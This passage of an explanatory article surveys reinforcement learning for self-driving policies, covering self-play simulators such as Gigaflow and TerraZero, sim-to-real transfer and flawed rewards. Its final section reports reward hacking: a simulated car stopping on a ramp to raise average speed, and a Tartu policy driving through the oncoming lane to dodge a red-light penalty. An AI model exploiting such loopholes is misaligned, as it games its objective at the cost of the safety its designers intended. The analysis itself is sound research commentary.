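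Some of the algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), come from work on language models. In GRPO, the policy generates several paths for the same scene, and the algorithm compares each path's reward with the group's average. If three paths earn 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so the first two become more probable and the third less so. The group average replaces the critic network used in PPO.

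Developers can also learn from human interventions without waiting for a long drive to end. TakeAD, a method from Yang and colleagues, uses moments when a human took over to build pairs of better and worse behaviour, then trains an imitation policy to prefer the better one. Wayve's original signal also came from interventions, but TakeAD gets some information from each one about what the car should have done.

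NVIDIA publishes driving models and tools for training them. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper about why leading driving models fail at simple turns, cites several of these, including Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model with 10 billion parameters; AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator; and AlpaGym, which is used to post-train Alpamayo models in closed loop. An earlier model, Alpamayo-R1, was meant to handle rare situations by combining reasoning about a scene with predicting the car's actions.

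Such tools make closed-loop RL available to developers that can't build a simulator themselves, but their availability shows little about how much safer the resulting cars are. Driving models with billions of parameters are also harder to train this way than the small networks that control legged robots, because each simulated decision takes far more computing.

### Practising in reconstructed streets

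A policy that drives from camera images needs a simulator that can produce them. Video-game graphics often look too different from real streets. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead rebuilds real scenes from recordings with *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The simulator can then quickly draw what the camera would see if the policy steered slightly away from the recorded path.

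The team, from Huazhong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, started with 2,000 hours of human driving and trained the policy in three stages.

1. The network learned to recognise lanes, traffic lights and other road users.
2. It learned to plan by imitating the human drivers.
3. It practised with PPO in 3,968 reconstructed scenes, all chosen because they involved dense traffic and a high risk of collision. Between rounds of RL, it continued to train on human recordings.

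The reward in the third stage consists only of penalties. The policy loses points if the car hits a moving road user or a fixed object, strays too far from the human driver's path, or faces too far away from the human driver's direction. Any of these also ends the attempt, because the reconstructed images usually become unreliable afterwards.

Penalties like these are rare and don't show what the policy should have done, so the team added direct hints. If the car hits something ahead, training makes braking more probable. If it hits a fixed object on its left, training favours steering right. Without these hints, using PPO alone, the policy collided in 24.9% of test scenes, slightly more often than after imitation alone.

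The team then tested different mixtures of RL and imitation in the third stage, using 337 scenes that were not part of the training.

| RL steps per imitation step | Collisions | Distance from the human path (imitation only = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 100 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 115 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 108 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 136 |
| RL only | 14.3% | 145 |

The best mixture of RL and imitation reduced the number of scenes with collisions from about 77 to 30. Imitation still mattered, since RL alone led to more collisions and took the car further from where a human would have driven. The best ratio is less certain, because the results for four and eight RL steps differ by only about 12 scenes. Gao and colleagues also report a collision rate three times lower than those of other imitation methods, which ranged from 27% to 34%. The comparison with their own imitation-only policy is more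 informative, because it uses the same network and differs mainly in not using RL.

A collision rate of 8.9% would be disastrous on a road, but these scenes were selected for their danger. Many of the collisions may also have been artificial because, as in the Waymo experiment, other road users followed their recordings and didn't react. The images were also worse for pedestrians, dim light and views that the original cameras hadn't covered. The penalty for leaving the human driver's path also limits what the policy can discover. It may lose points for a wide swerve into an empty lane, even when that is the safest response.

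### Self-play: learning to drive without human data

Replayed traffic can't respond to a car that does something new. In *self-play*, copies of the same policy control all or most of the road users, so they all react to one another and the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. Apple researchers took this approach much further with a simulator called Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*.

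#### A very fast, simple world

Gigaflow simulates driving without rendering images. Each simulated road user receives points that mark the lanes, road edges and stop lines, along with the positions, sizes and speeds of others nearby, but not their destinations. Every 0.3 seconds, the road user chooses one of 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration.

The Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. One policy network controls all of them, from pedestrians to lorries, so the computer can calculate millions of decisions in a single batch. The network has only about 3 million parameters. In one hour, the simulator produces 7.2 million km of driving, or 42 years of experience.

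The full training run simulated 1.6 billion km and 9,500 years of driving in less than ten days. At the team's estimate of under $5 per million km, the computing cost less than $8,000. The driving took place on variations of eight artificial maps with 136 km of road in total. The team stretched, skewed and mirrored the maps, and placed road users and their destinations at random.

#### Randomized rewards

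Gigaflow gives each road user its own reward weights at the start of an attempt, because a policy would learn to rely on perfect cooperation if all drivers had the same rewards. All road users earn a point for reaching each destination along their route. They lose points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing red lights, reversing and uncomfortable acceleration, and the size of these penalties varies between road users.

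For a collision, the penalty is

c + 0.1 × speed in metres per second

where c is a random number between 0 and 3. A collision at 10 metres per second costs the most careful drivers 4 points. It costs the most reckless only 1, as much as they earn by reaching one destination. The policy receives its own weights as an input, but not those of the other drivers, so it has to be ready for both kinds. After training, engineers can set the weights to make it drive cautiously, without retraining.

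The team also made some drivers faulty. Up to 5% occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The policy drove among these drivers but didn't train on their experience.

#### Discarding ordinary driving

Most driving is uneventful, even in Gigaflow. When a car follows an empty lane, the critic predicts the outcome well, so the advantage of each action is close to zero and PPO learns almost nothing from it. *Advantage filtering* discards these moments before the compute-heavy part of training. It keeps a moment only if the size of its advantage, positive or negative, is at least 1% of the recent maximum.

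The filter removed about 80% of the data and made training 2.3 times faster, from 530,000 to 1.2 million steps per second. The policy trained with the filter also performed better. In a shorter comparison, the policy trained without it levelled off at a much lower score on one set of CARLA routes.

Some skills took billions of training steps to learn. In a test where several motorway lanes narrowed to one, cars still crashed after 100 million steps. They sometimes merged successfully from the far lane after 10 billion steps, and all of them did so reliably after 100 billion.

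### How well did Gigaflow's policy drive elsewhere?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three outside benchmarks without further training. CARLA is an artificial world with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. nuPlan and Waymax start from short recordings of real traffic, and simple rules then control the other cars. All scores are out of 100.

| Benchmark | Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier result |
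|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Three sets of longer routes, averaged | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | 1,118 scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 44,097 scenes | 99.2 | 94.3 |

It is impressive that one policy beat all the earlier methods, each of which had been trained or designed for a particular benchmark. Gigaflow's eight training maps came from CARLA, but the real-world maps in nuPlan and Waymax were new to the policy. The size of the lead is harder to interpret. The team devised the overall Waymax score itself, multiplying progress by the share of scenes in which the car neither crashed nor left the road, and the lead on nuPlan was only 1.6 points.

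The policy had 187 collisions on Waymax. The team reviewed all of them and blamed the policy for only five. In most of the others, a rule-controlled car drove into the policy's car, or the scene began with two road users already overlapping. This seems plausible, since cars that follow simple rules can behave strangely, but the developers were judging their own system.

These tests also gave the policy a description of the scene instead of camera images. In nuPlan and Waymax, that description came from real sensor data and contained some mistakes, such as wrong traffic-light states. The policy coped with these mistakes, but software had already done most of the work of finding and measuring the other road users.

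### What does 17.5 years between incidents mean?

In a separate test in Gigaflow's own simulator, a car drove on average more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years without stopping, before it hit something or left the road. These figures imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, which is typical for a busy city.

The conditions were much easier than in training. Each world contained 50 vehicles, all controlled by the same policy and set to drive cautiously. The team removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements and used regular traffic lights. The policy made 15 decisions a second instead of about three, and perceived vehicles as 10 cm larger on each side. The smallest vehicle was 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians or bicycles.

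Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention for reference that American drivers average one police-reported crash every 829,000 km, and that a study in San Francisco found one crash every 24,800 km. These figures don't show that the policy is 4 to 120 times safer than a person, because the simulated cars met only careful copies of themselves, which had learned the same habits. Human drivers have to deal with rain, children, broken traffic lights and other people's mistakes.

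The figure shows that RL can make errors extremely rare when a policy drives in the simulated world it was trained in. Faults in the simulator itself even became an important cause of recorded incidents. Some cars appeared to have left the road because the map contained gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes. The result also makes Gigaflow useful for simulating long periods of traffic. But the figure can't be converted into a crash rate for real roads, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that any claim about the physical world must wait until someone has transferred such a policy to it.

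### TerraZero adds real maps and unusual hazards

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, July 2026) is a self-play system from the simulation company Applied Intuition. Like Gigaflow, it uses randomized rewards and a small network that receives positions instead of images. The two differ mainly in the simulated world where the policy trains.

TerraZero takes its road layouts from CARLA and from Waymo and nuPlan recordings, but doesn't use the driving behaviour in those recordings. It adds hazards that Gigaflow lacked, including roadworks, crashed cars, parked vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians. Hand-written rules control some of the other cars, so the policy has to learn to handle cars that drive differently from it. Pedestrians, cyclists, cars and lorries move according to different physical models.

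TerraZero simulates 2.8 million steps per second on eight graphics processors. Wu and colleagues list Gigaflow at 530,000, but that is its speed without advantage filtering. Gigaflow's full speed is 1.2 million, which makes TerraZero a little more than twice as fast, though the two teams didn't run their systems side by side.

On nuPlan, TerraZero's policy scored 94.19, compared with 93.8 for Gigaflow. It scored higher on avoiding collisions and slightly lower on progress. The difference is small, and TerraZero had an advantage because its policy was trained on nuPlan's road layouts and Gigaflow's was not. PDM-Closed, a planner with hand-written rules, scores 92.13 on the same test. Ordinary traffic scenes therefore no longer distinguish the best systems very well.

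The stronger evidence comes from InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes to nuPlan scenes. TerraZero's policy scored 70.87 on the official 80 scenes, while the best earlier planner scored 63.66 and PDM-Closed scored 42. TerraZero scored 71.31 on a larger set of 335 scenes, so its lead doesn't depend on a favorable choice of scenes. The policy's main weakness was making too little progress along the route.

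Wu and colleagues attribute the result to practice, since many InterPlan situations resemble hazards that their simulator generates. This supports the idea that engineers can prepare a policy for rare events by adding them to self-play, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle a hazard that nobody thought to include. Wu and colleagues also adjusted the policy's reward weights for each benchmark, though without retraining it.

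### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Human driving data | What the policy receives in training | Other traffic | Tests on a real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the car (Kendall and colleagues) | None | Real camera images | None | 250 metres of private road |
| Imitation and RL (Lu and colleagues) | Over 100,000 miles | Positions from recordings | Replayed | None |
| Reconstructed streets (Gao and colleagues) | 2,000 hours | Reconstructed camera images | Replayed | None |
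| Self-play in Gigaflow (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues) | None | Simulated positions | Reacts | None |
| Self-play in TerraZero (Wu and colleagues) | Maps only | Simulated positions | Reacts | None |

The simulators are realistic in different ways. Reconstructed streets give the policy images close to what a car's cameras would show, but the surrounding traffic is recorded and can't react to the policy. In self-play, the traffic does react, but the policy doesn't have to perceive its surroundings from sensor data. Self-play also doesn't inherently encourage human driving habits, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that a policy which only maximizes reward may behave in ways human drivers don't expect.

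Self-play is cheap per kilometre. More of the cost is in building the simulator and finding its faults, and the results are hard to reproduce. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), which describes work on a self-play policy for the Estonian city of Tartu, reports that its policies fell short of Gigaflow's scores. Imitation needs a fleet of cars to collect data, though a large company may already have one. Training on reconstructed streets needs the recordings and a separate 3D model for every scene, and the computer has to render new images throughout training.

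Developers can combine these methods. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adding human recordings or realistic camera images to self-play. *SHRED* (2026) describes TerraTransfer, which connects a self-play policy to a network already trained to interpret images, so the combined system can drive from cameras without human demonstrations. If this works on real cars, it would remove one of self-play's main limitations without rendering images for billions of kilometres of driving.

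So far, there is little evidence from real vehicles of how much RL improves driving. Yang and colleagues list the lack of real-vehicle tests among the main problems in judging post-trained driving policies. Waymo operates driverless taxis, but how much RL contributes to their driving isn't public. The size of RL's benefit is therefore known only from simulators, most of which lack either realistic images or traffic that reacts to the car.

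## What breaks when a driving policy moves from the simulator to the road?

A policy that drives well in a simulator can fail on a real road for several unrelated reasons. The car may respond differently to the same command, the cameras may produce images unlike any in training, and other people may not behave like the simulated ones. Most research projects work on one or two of these gaps and avoid the others during testing, for example by driving on an empty track.

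### The car responds differently

How a car responds to steering depends on its tyre temperature and pressure, its load and the road surface. Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, consider it infeasible to model all of this accurately. Their group at the Bundeswehr University Munich instead lets the policy drive a virtual car, and an ordinary controller makes the real car follow the virtual one.

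The virtual car is a *kinematic bicycle model*, which merges each pair of wheels into one and ignores tyre slip. Its heading changes at the rate

(speed / distance between the axles) × tan(steering angle)

In a simple simulator, a car moving at 10 metres per second, with axles 2.6 metres apart and its front wheels turned by 5 degrees, turns at about 19 degrees per second. A real car turns slightly later, and often slightly less, because its steering takes time to move and its tyres slip.

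The team used RL to train a policy to follow random paths in this simple world by choosing the acceleration and steering speed. They then trained a second network to copy the policy and output the next four seconds of commands. On the road, the system repeats four steps every tenth of a second.

1. The network's first command moves the virtual car, which started at the real car's position and speed.
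2. The real car aims for the place where the virtual car was one step earlier. A conventional steering controller keeps it on the virtual car's path.
3. The real car copies the virtual car's acceleration, with a correction. It adds 1.5 m/s² for every metre it is behind its target and 1 m/s² for every metre per second it is too slow.
4. If the real car still falls too far behind, the virtual car waits for a step. If the real car overtakes, the virtual car takes two steps at once.

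The policy therefore always deals with the physics it trained on, and the conventional controller absorbs the difference.

The team tested this on a closed, paved site. The car followed a 1.9 km route that a human had driven beforehand, at up to 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h). On average, it was 2.9 cm to the side of the virtual car's path and 6.8 cm ahead of or behind its target. The largest errors, 18.5 and 50 cm respectively, occurred as the car started moving.

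These figures measure how closely the real car followed the virtual one, not how well the policy drove. Precise satellite positioning located the car, so the test didn't depend on cameras. The researchers expect the method to cope with changes in tyres, friction and weather, but they tested only one car on one surface. They also warn that alignment may fail in a skid, where the bicycle model is badly wrong.

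### The camera shows something else

Simulated camera images rarely look exactly like real ones. One solution is to give the policy a simplified map instead. The simulator draws this map directly, and on the road a separate perception network builds it from sensor data.

The Munich group took this approach in its next project, *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026). The group used a bird's-eye map of the 60 by 60 metres around the car, with each 25 cm cell labelled as drivable, semi-drivable (such as grass), not drivable or unknown. The simulator doesn't have to draw trees or shadows, so the team could generate 3,800 training maps from random noise, much as Minecraft generates landscapes. They trained the policy with PPO for a billion steps, which took 68 hours on one graphics processor. On the real cars, a network called BEVFusion turned camera and lidar data into the same kind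 of map, and the team used trajectory alignment to move the cars.

Two cars, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, were each meant to drive three laps of a 3 km track with hairpin bends, containers, construction barriers and tall grass. They covered 17.3 of the planned 18 km without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h. The heavier car stopped on its last lap, in rain and fading light, at a narrow gap it had driven through one lap earlier. The perception network now showed the obstacles as larger, and the car no longer seemed to fit.

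Two further tests help to separate the gaps. When the team switched off trajectory alignment and applied the policy's commands directly, one car missed the first curve and stopped in front of an obstacle. The team gives no failure rate, but the result suggests that differences in vehicle dynamics matter even at moderate speeds. In the second test, both cars drove around an easier track. When each car used its own perception, their speeds at the same place differed by 0.32 metres per second on average. When both received the same ready-made map, the difference fell to 0.15, so perception caused about half of the original difference.

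The map also limits how fast the policy can drive. It extends only 30 metres ahead, and stopping from 35 km/h takes 28.4 metres at the gentle braking the team allowed. All the obstacles on the track stood still, so the experiment did not test the policy in traffic.

#### One camera and a flat road

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, tried a cheaper version at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, with a single front camera. A network labels each pixel of the image, for example as road or vehicle. Simple geometry then projects the labels onto the ground, on the assumption that the road is flat:

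distance = camera height / tan(angle below the horizon)

The camera sits 1.7 metres above the road, so a point 5 degrees below the horizon is about 19 metres away and a point 4 degrees below it is about 24 metres away. At this range, an error of one degree changes an object's estimated distance by about a car's length.

The resulting maps were poor. In tests in the CARLA simulator, they marked 51% of the area as road when the correct figure was 31%, and the marked positions of vehicles and pedestrians overlapped with the true ones by less than 1%. The policy therefore trained first with perfect maps and then with flawed ones made from simulated camera images, so it could learn to drive with the kind of map it would get on the road. It output a path curvature and a speed, which the van's own software converted into steering and throttle. Adapting this software to the van took about 30 minutes.

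The real-world tests took place on one day in December 2025, with an electric Ford van limited to 15 km/h and a safety driver on board. The team ran each task 20 times with two policies that used the same perception and control software but had trained with different rewards.

| Task | Successes, main policy | Successes, simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another vehicle | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
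| Pass a stationary obstacle | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Respond to a stop sign | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With so few runs, 15 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 51% to 91%. The van also had rules that made it brake if an obstacle came too close, so the results reflect the whole system, not just the policy. The comparison does show that good perception and control software can't make up for a policy that learned the wrong behaviour.

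The real tasks were much easier than the simulated ones. On longer CARLA routes with dense traffic and traffic lights, the main policy succeeded 27% of the time with flawed maps, compared with 57% for the original policy, which had perfect maps and direct control. Both had trained in a single simulated town, and in four new towns neither succeeded more than 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar road layouts create a separate gap that better cameras and controllers can't close. The van drove on straight or gently curved roads, where this gap was small.

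### Gigapixel: learning to drive among boxes

Many developers prefer a network that plans directly from camera images, because a labelled map leaves out everything that has no label. But realistic images are slow to generate. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces Gigapixel, a simulator that instead draws vehicles and people as plain boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. This lets one graphics processor simulate 50,000 steps per second. Training has three stages.

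1. RL trains a small teacher network by self-play on positions instead of images, much as in Gigaflow.
2. A larger student network learns to drive from images of the box world. It controls every vehicle in the scene. For each situation the student reaches, the teacher drives on in a copy of the simulator, and the student learns to predict the resulting path. This is the DAgger method again, with self-play traffic.
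3. The student then learns to interpret real photographs. The team pairs each photograph with a box-world picture of the same moment and adjusts only the perception part of the network. The planning part stays as it was.

The camera policy therefore never trains with RL. When the team tried RL directly on images with a smaller network, it needed about 3,000 times as many steps as DAgger to reach the same score.

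In the third stage, training minimizes

difference between the planned paths + λ × (photo signals − box signals)²

The signals are the numbers that the perception part passes to the planner. If a photograph of a lorry produces the same numbers as a picture of a box, the planner can react as it did in training. On one benchmark, the score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 when the team left out the second term, and to 15.8 when it also let the planner change.

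Rowe and colleagues evaluated two versions of the network on two benchmarks. HUGSIM runs the policy in closed loop in reconstructed real scenes. NAVSIM-v2 grades each plan separately, and some plans start slightly off the recorded path. Scores are out of 100.

| Network | Training | HUGSIM | NAVSIM-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans a single path | Imitation | 20.7 | 25.5 |
| Plans a single path | Gigapixel | 33.2 | 29.5 |
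| Chooses among 64 paths | Imitation | 35.7 | 48.3 |
| Chooses among 64 paths | Imitation with extra recovery data | 38.1 | 54.7 |
| Chooses among 64 paths | Gigapixel | 38.5 | 50.1 |

Gigapixel helped the simpler network most. With the better network, it gained only a few points over ordinary imitation and did worse on NAVSIM-v2 than imitation with extra examples of recovering from mistakes. In further HUGSIM tests with the simpler network, imitation in the box world scored 18.6, DAgger with one policy-controlled car scored 30.1, and DAgger with self-play traffic scored 33.2. These scores suggest that closed-loop practice contributed much more to the gain than surrounding the car with copies of itself.

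In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles behave aggressively, the better Gigapixel policy scored 21.6, compared with 32.5 for an ordinary imitation policy. The Gigapixel policy gave way and often got stuck, while the imitation policy tended to drive fast and escape. Across the whole benchmark, the Gigapixel policy's collisions were slower, averaging 1.95 metres per second compared with 5.27 for the imitation policy.

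Nobody has reported testing these policies on a road, and benchmark scores can be a poor guide to road use. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the driver-assistance software openpilot on HUGSIM, where it scored only 18.2, mainly because it often stalled. People use openpilot on public roads every day, but it has no route to follow, and the driver handles junctions. After the researchers added a route input and retrained part of the network without RL, it scored 46.0, well above Gigapixel's 38.5. The two teams' figures aren't fully comparable, though, as the 64-path imitation network scored 35.7 in Rowe's tests and 32.2 in Gao and Liu's.

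A simulator that models the world as boxes also can't represent debris, bad weather or glare. Even if a policy learns to recognise a wet road from photographs, it can't practise braking on one in this simulator.

### Other people follow different rules

Suppose two cars meet where parked vehicles leave room for only one. It works equally well if the car going uphill always waits or if the car going downhill always does, so a reward for progress and safety would be the same under either rule. In self-play, whichever rule appears first can spread because copies of the policy learn to expect it. If a human driver on the road follows the other rule, both cars go or both wait.

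Gigaflow reduces this problem by giving drivers different reward weights, but the drivers still share one policy. Rewards can also encourage habits that no human has. *SPACeR* gives the examples of speeding up unnaturally to reach a destination and swerving too sharply to avoid a collision.

#### Anchoring self-play to human driving

SPACeR, a method from Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, adds a model of human driving to self-play. The researchers first train this reference model on recorded traffic. For every road user at every step, it estimates how likely a human would be to make each of 200 short movements. Self-play then maximizes

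task reward + α × log H − β × D

H is the probability that the reference model gives to the chosen movement. D measures how far the policy's whole range of choices is from the human one:

D = sum over all movements of P × log(P / H)

where P is the policy's own probability for each movement. If a policy goes first 90% of the time where humans do so 50% of the time, D is about 0.37. If humans do so only 10% of the time, D rises to about 1.76. If the policy matches them exactly, D is zero.

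Most of the improvement in the experiments came from D. Rewarding likely movements through log H alone didn't improve realism, probably because it pushes the policy towards the single most common choice, while real drivers' choices vary. The reference model is needed only in training. The finished policy has about 65,000 parameters and runs roughly ten times faster than competing imitation models.

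The researchers measured realism with the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated speeds, distances and road positions with recorded ones. Self-play without the anchor scored 0.710 out of a possible 1.

| Model | Training | Realism | Collisions | Leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | Imitation | 0.720 | 17% | 13% |
| CAT-K | Imitation, refined in closed loop | 0.766 | 6% | 9% |
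| SPACeR | Anchored self-play | 0.741 | Below 6% | Below 9% |

SPACeR is somewhat less human-like than CAT-K but has fewer collisions. This trade-off isn't fixed, since SMART does worse than SPACeR on both. The realism score is also an imperfect measure of human driving. CAT-K has the highest score even though it crashes in 6% of eight-second stretches, more often than real drivers do. The score can drop when a car safely goes straight on where the recorded driver turned into a car park, and it can rise when a model repeats a collision that came from a sensor error in the recording.

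#### Is human data necessary?

*SHRED*, an October 2026 paper that shares several authors with SPACeR, challenges the need for an anchor. It uses self-play without human driving data, and gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists each their own physics, goals and rewards, so pedestrians, for example, prefer pavements and crossings. On the 2024 version of the Waymo challenge, SHRED scored 0.721 and SPACeR 0.717. SHRED was better at interactions between road users, and SPACeR at staying in realistic positions on the road. SHRED's score fell to 0.686 when all road users had the same physics and rewards.

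Training with more realistic road users also improved the policy's own driving. On the official InterPlan test of unusual hazards, SHRED scored 67.5, while a version trained with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists scored 54.2. The difference was smaller on a larger set of scenes, at 70.1 versus 66.7.

The overall realism scores of SHRED and SPACeR are too close to show whether human data is necessary. SHRED says that right-of-way conventions may not emerge if the rewards don't include them. Comparing simulated traffic with recordings also can't show whether a human driver would understand what the car is about to do, because the people in a recording never react to the car. Neither team has tested this kind of understanding on a road.

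### Why did walking transfer earlier?

By 2020, ANYmal was walking through mud and snow with a policy trained only in simulation. By 2026, the policies from Munich and Wisconsin had driven on a test track and in a few staged scenes. One explanation is that engineers can't measure the other people on a road the way they can measure a robot's body. Mistakes are also more serious on the road, where they can kill someone, while a robot that falls can often get up and try again.

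Being able to measure a robot's body explains little of the difference between walking and driving, because a car's body can be measured too. Simple driving on an empty road also transferred at about the same time as walking. Steinecker and colleagues list a 2019 project in which an RL policy controlled a real car at low speed, and a 2020 project in which a policy trained in simulation steered a car at constant speed. The motor measurements that got ANYmal walking also date from 2019.

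Legged robots also cope with conditions that nobody has measured. Lin and Sun (2025) point out in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a robot on snow and a robot on dry ground may start from the same sensor readings and still move differently. Walking policies can handle this because a slipping foot reveals the friction within a fraction of a second, and the other feet can often prevent a fall. A driving policy, however, may be unable to detect another driver's decision to pull out until it is too late to brake. Whether a policy can detect an unknown condition in time to react may matter more than whether engineers could measure it in advance.

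The explanation also leaves out perception. The first successful ANYmal policies were blind and relied on joint and motion sensors, whose readings are much easier to simulate than camera images. A car must sense its surroundings to drive. The height map that ANYmal used later was a simplification similar to MILER's labelled map.

Two projects have put learned driving systems in traffic with people, but neither shows that a policy trained only in simulation can do all the driving there. The cars on Interstate 24 ran an RL policy in rush-hour traffic, but it could only adjust their cruise control, and each car had a trained driver. Waymo's driverless taxis go further and show that a largely learned system can drive among people, but Waymo also uses human driving data.

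Part of the difference is that driving demands a higher success rate. In 2021, getting a four-legged robot down a flight of trail steps in 70% of attempts was a good research result. The Wisconsin van's 75% success rate at a stop sign would be unacceptable in traffic, even if its sim-to-real gap were no larger than the robot's.

Legged robots have also had little contact with people so far. ANYmal didn't have to negotiate right of way with anyone on its mountain hike, and researchers have tested walking policies far more on rough ground than in crowds. If other people are the main obstacle to transfer, legged robots should face the same problem once they work around people. A 100 kg humanoid working beside people would lose both of walking's advantages, because its engineers can't measure how its co-workers will behave, and it could injure those co-workers if it fell.

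## What goes wrong when the reward leaves something out?

A policy can transfer perfectly from the simulator to the real world and still behave badly if its reward encouraged bad behaviour in training. Measuring the motors or improving the camera images doesn't fix this.

When a policy finds an effective way to collect reward that its designers didn't intend, this is usually called *reward hacking*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two overlapping causes. If the scoring rule is flawed, engineers have to change what they reward. If the simulated world has a bug or a missing rule that lets the policy skip the task, they have to repair the simulator. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, dislike the term because it implies the policy is at fault for correctly maximizing a reward that people designed badly.

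*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated car, controlled by RL, that has to join a motorway from a ramp. The designers wanted short journeys for everyone, but the reward measured average speed. Policies with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the motorway then never had to brake, so the average speed rose even though the stopped car got nowhere.

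Here the reward measured the wrong quantity. A reward can also measure the right quantities but weight them badly, or cover too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its motorways can push congestion into side streets. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards across traffic and three unrelated tasks. Five made the true result worse, and in four of those cases the decline came suddenly as the neural network grew. The remaining four rewards did not make it worse, so a faulty reward isn't always harmful.

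### Running red lights in Tartu

The University of Tartu's self-play project shows what such faults look like in a driving policy. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, from August 2026, describes two policies trained on a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. The team hopes to run such a policy on a real car in the city. It largely copied Gigaflow's method but used smaller networks, and it trained each policy for 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor.

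The team tested the policies in the CARLA simulator, where cars respond differently to commands. Early versions steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. The team solved this with domain randomization, multiplying each car's steering and acceleration during training by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 that the policy couldn't observe.

The policies could then drive in CARLA, but badly. On one set of routes they scored 30 and 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The policy that scored 29 completed 84% of each route on average, so it lost most of its points through infractions. Few of these were collisions with other road users. Across three CARLA benchmarks, it hit other vehicles 15 times and a pedestrian once, broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

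Red lights were a bigger problem. The team watched recordings of 110 violations and found that about 84% came from a difference between the training rule and CARLA's rule. In training, a car lost points if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but not yet fully entered the junction when the light changes, so a policy that had learned the training rule well still kept committing violations.

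The remaining 16% or so, about 18 cases, were reward hacking. The simulated stop line covered only the lane leading into the junction, so the policy steered into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the red light without losing any points.

The reward had no penalty for running stop signs. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common there, and the team didn't want cars to stop at every line. In CARLA, the policy stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. Of 117 violations, 62% happened when there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign, and in 14% it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

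The team also staged 63 encounters on the Tartu map between a car on a main road and a car at a stop line on a side road. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. The policy had learned to avoid crashes without learning who has priority. It also treated pedestrians inconsistently, stopping for someone waiting at a crossing in 39% of tests and driving across in front of someone already walking in 15%.

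The team proposes an extra penalty for driving through a junction on red, larger networks and longer training. It's unclear whether a larger network would help with the loophole. Gigaflow used a larger network with apparently similar traffic-light rules and rarely ran a red light, but in Pan's experiments larger networks were often the ones that found the loopholes.

### What does a crash cost?

The published reward also makes it possible to calculate how much risk the training tolerated. A Tartu car earns 0.25 for each waypoint it reaches, and a collision with another vehicle costs

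C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second)

where C is a random number between 0 and 1 that differs between drivers. For the most careful driver, C is 1, so a crash at 10 metres per second costs 2 points, the value of eight waypoints. Eight is also the most a car can have in one attempt.

If C is at least 0.5, a crash also ends the attempt. Suppose the most careful driver still has four waypoints ahead, worth 1 point. A crash now costs 3 points in total: the penalty of 2 and the 1 point it can no longer earn. Suppose also that a risky overtaking manoeuvre would let it reach one additional waypoint. Ignoring discounting and some very small reward terms, overtaking has the higher expected reward if the chance of a crash is below

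0.25 / (0.25 + 3) = 7.7%

If the attempt continued after a crash, the threshold would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 2), or 11.1%. Ending the attempt therefore makes the policy more cautious, but the reward still favours taking a one-in-fourteen chance of a crash at 36 km/h to reach one waypoint. The policy crashed far less often than this suggests, probably because it could usually reach its waypoints without such risks.

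### When does driving score better than staying parked?

Knox and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a test. They surveyed 19 papers on RL for driving and studied ten closely, of which nine had enough information for the test. For each reward, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Most people would rather leave the car parked, but seven of the nine rewards scored the drive that ended in a crash higher.

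They then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked. If a share p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash halfway, the two options are equal when

score for parking = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash

The average distance between crashes is then

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

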